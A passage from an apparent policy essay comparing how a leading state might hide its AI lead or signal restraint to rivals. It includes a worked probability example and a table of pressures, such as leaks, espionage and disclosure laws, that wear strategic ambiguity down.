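The evidence from the companies supports Vaynman and Volpe. Anthropic plans to automate AI research as part of an ordinary business, and developers use the same sites to serve customers and train models. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware. This might create a line like the one Israel had. It would help an inspector recognise which systems belonged to the military, but it would not help them judge how capable those systems were.

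### Showing restraint instead

A state that worries about provoking its rivals could try to convince them that it won't use its AI against them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would commit not to threaten the survival of other states, even if its AI made that easy. It would not have to slow or hide its AI development.

They divide the possible measures into two classes. Costly signals make a promise believable because a state that didn't mean it would be unwilling to accept the losses or risks involved. A president could, for example, publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the pledge could damage their reputation. Foreclosure guarantees would make the feared action difficult or impossible, whatever a later president wanted. Delaney mentions one possible safeguard, an American AI whose instructions forbid it to help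 overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a replacement that lacks the same rule.

Patell and Guest identify two problems with signals. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that AI might make a country so rich and powerful that a penalty that seems large today would later look trivial to it. The second is that intentions can change, because voters elect new leaders and overwhelming power may change what leaders want. Delaney doubts that the United States could do anything now that would bind it once it was dominant, and Hendrycks and Khoja say flatly that states can't trust rivals with superintelligence.

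Patell and Guest reply that restraint doesn't have to remove all fear. A rival has reason to attack only if it thinks three things are likely enough: that AI can make a state dominant, that the United States is on course to get such AI, and that it would use the AI to destroy or subjugate its rivals. Suppose the rival gives the first a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if those before it are true. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example attacks. If credible restraint lowers the third chance to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival holds back. The promise of restraint also needs to last only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

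If the United States hid its AI capability, its rivals would have to guess whether it was about to become dominant, and they might well overestimate its capability. They would also wonder why it was being secretive.

On this comparison, restraint seems the better choice for a state that is ahead and wants to avoid war, though this is a judgement about an untested proposal. Restraint is hard to combine with a hidden lead, because rivals can't check the instructions of a model they have never seen. Mueller notes more generally that a state can't both fully protect its AI and reassure others by leaving it open to attack.

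A state can keep some secrets and still reassure its rivals. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI and work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. He also recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that no single strike could destroy it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours making AI infrastructure more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it. A government that followed this advice could publish how good its models were while concealing where it kept the chips, just as nuclear powers announce that they have missile submarines but hide their locations.

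### What wears ambiguity down

Even a government that preferred silence would face several pressures at once. Some of these leave its official position unchanged. A spy may tell one foreign government everything without the public finding out, and a rival that finds the same method may also keep it secret. New disclosure laws make exceptions for national security, so they are more likely to expose a lead hidden inside a company than one inside a defence ministry. The speeds below are judgements based on the cases already described, and they assume a project at or near the frontier.

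| Pressure | What it reveals or destroys | Posture most at risk | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Public models catch up with the hidden one, or the state's own products show roughly how good it is | Hiding the size of a lead | Months; other developers have matched record models within one to eight |
| Departures and leaks | Staff disclose that a project exists or how capable its models are | Hiding a whole project | One to five years with about 2,000 staff, sooner with more |
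| Independent discovery | Another laboratory finds the same method or weakness | Refusing to discuss one capability | Days to months where many laboratories work on the problem; years where few do |
| Espionage | A rival government learns the methods or test results | Hiding a whole project | Months to years, perhaps without the state noticing |
| Law | Companies have to report on their models, finances or risks | Hiding the size of a lead, if companies build the models | Years to pass a law, then regular disclosures |
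| Use in conflict | Victims, soldiers or suppliers reveal that the state used AI | Refusing to discuss military use | Weeks for the fact of its use, years for the details |
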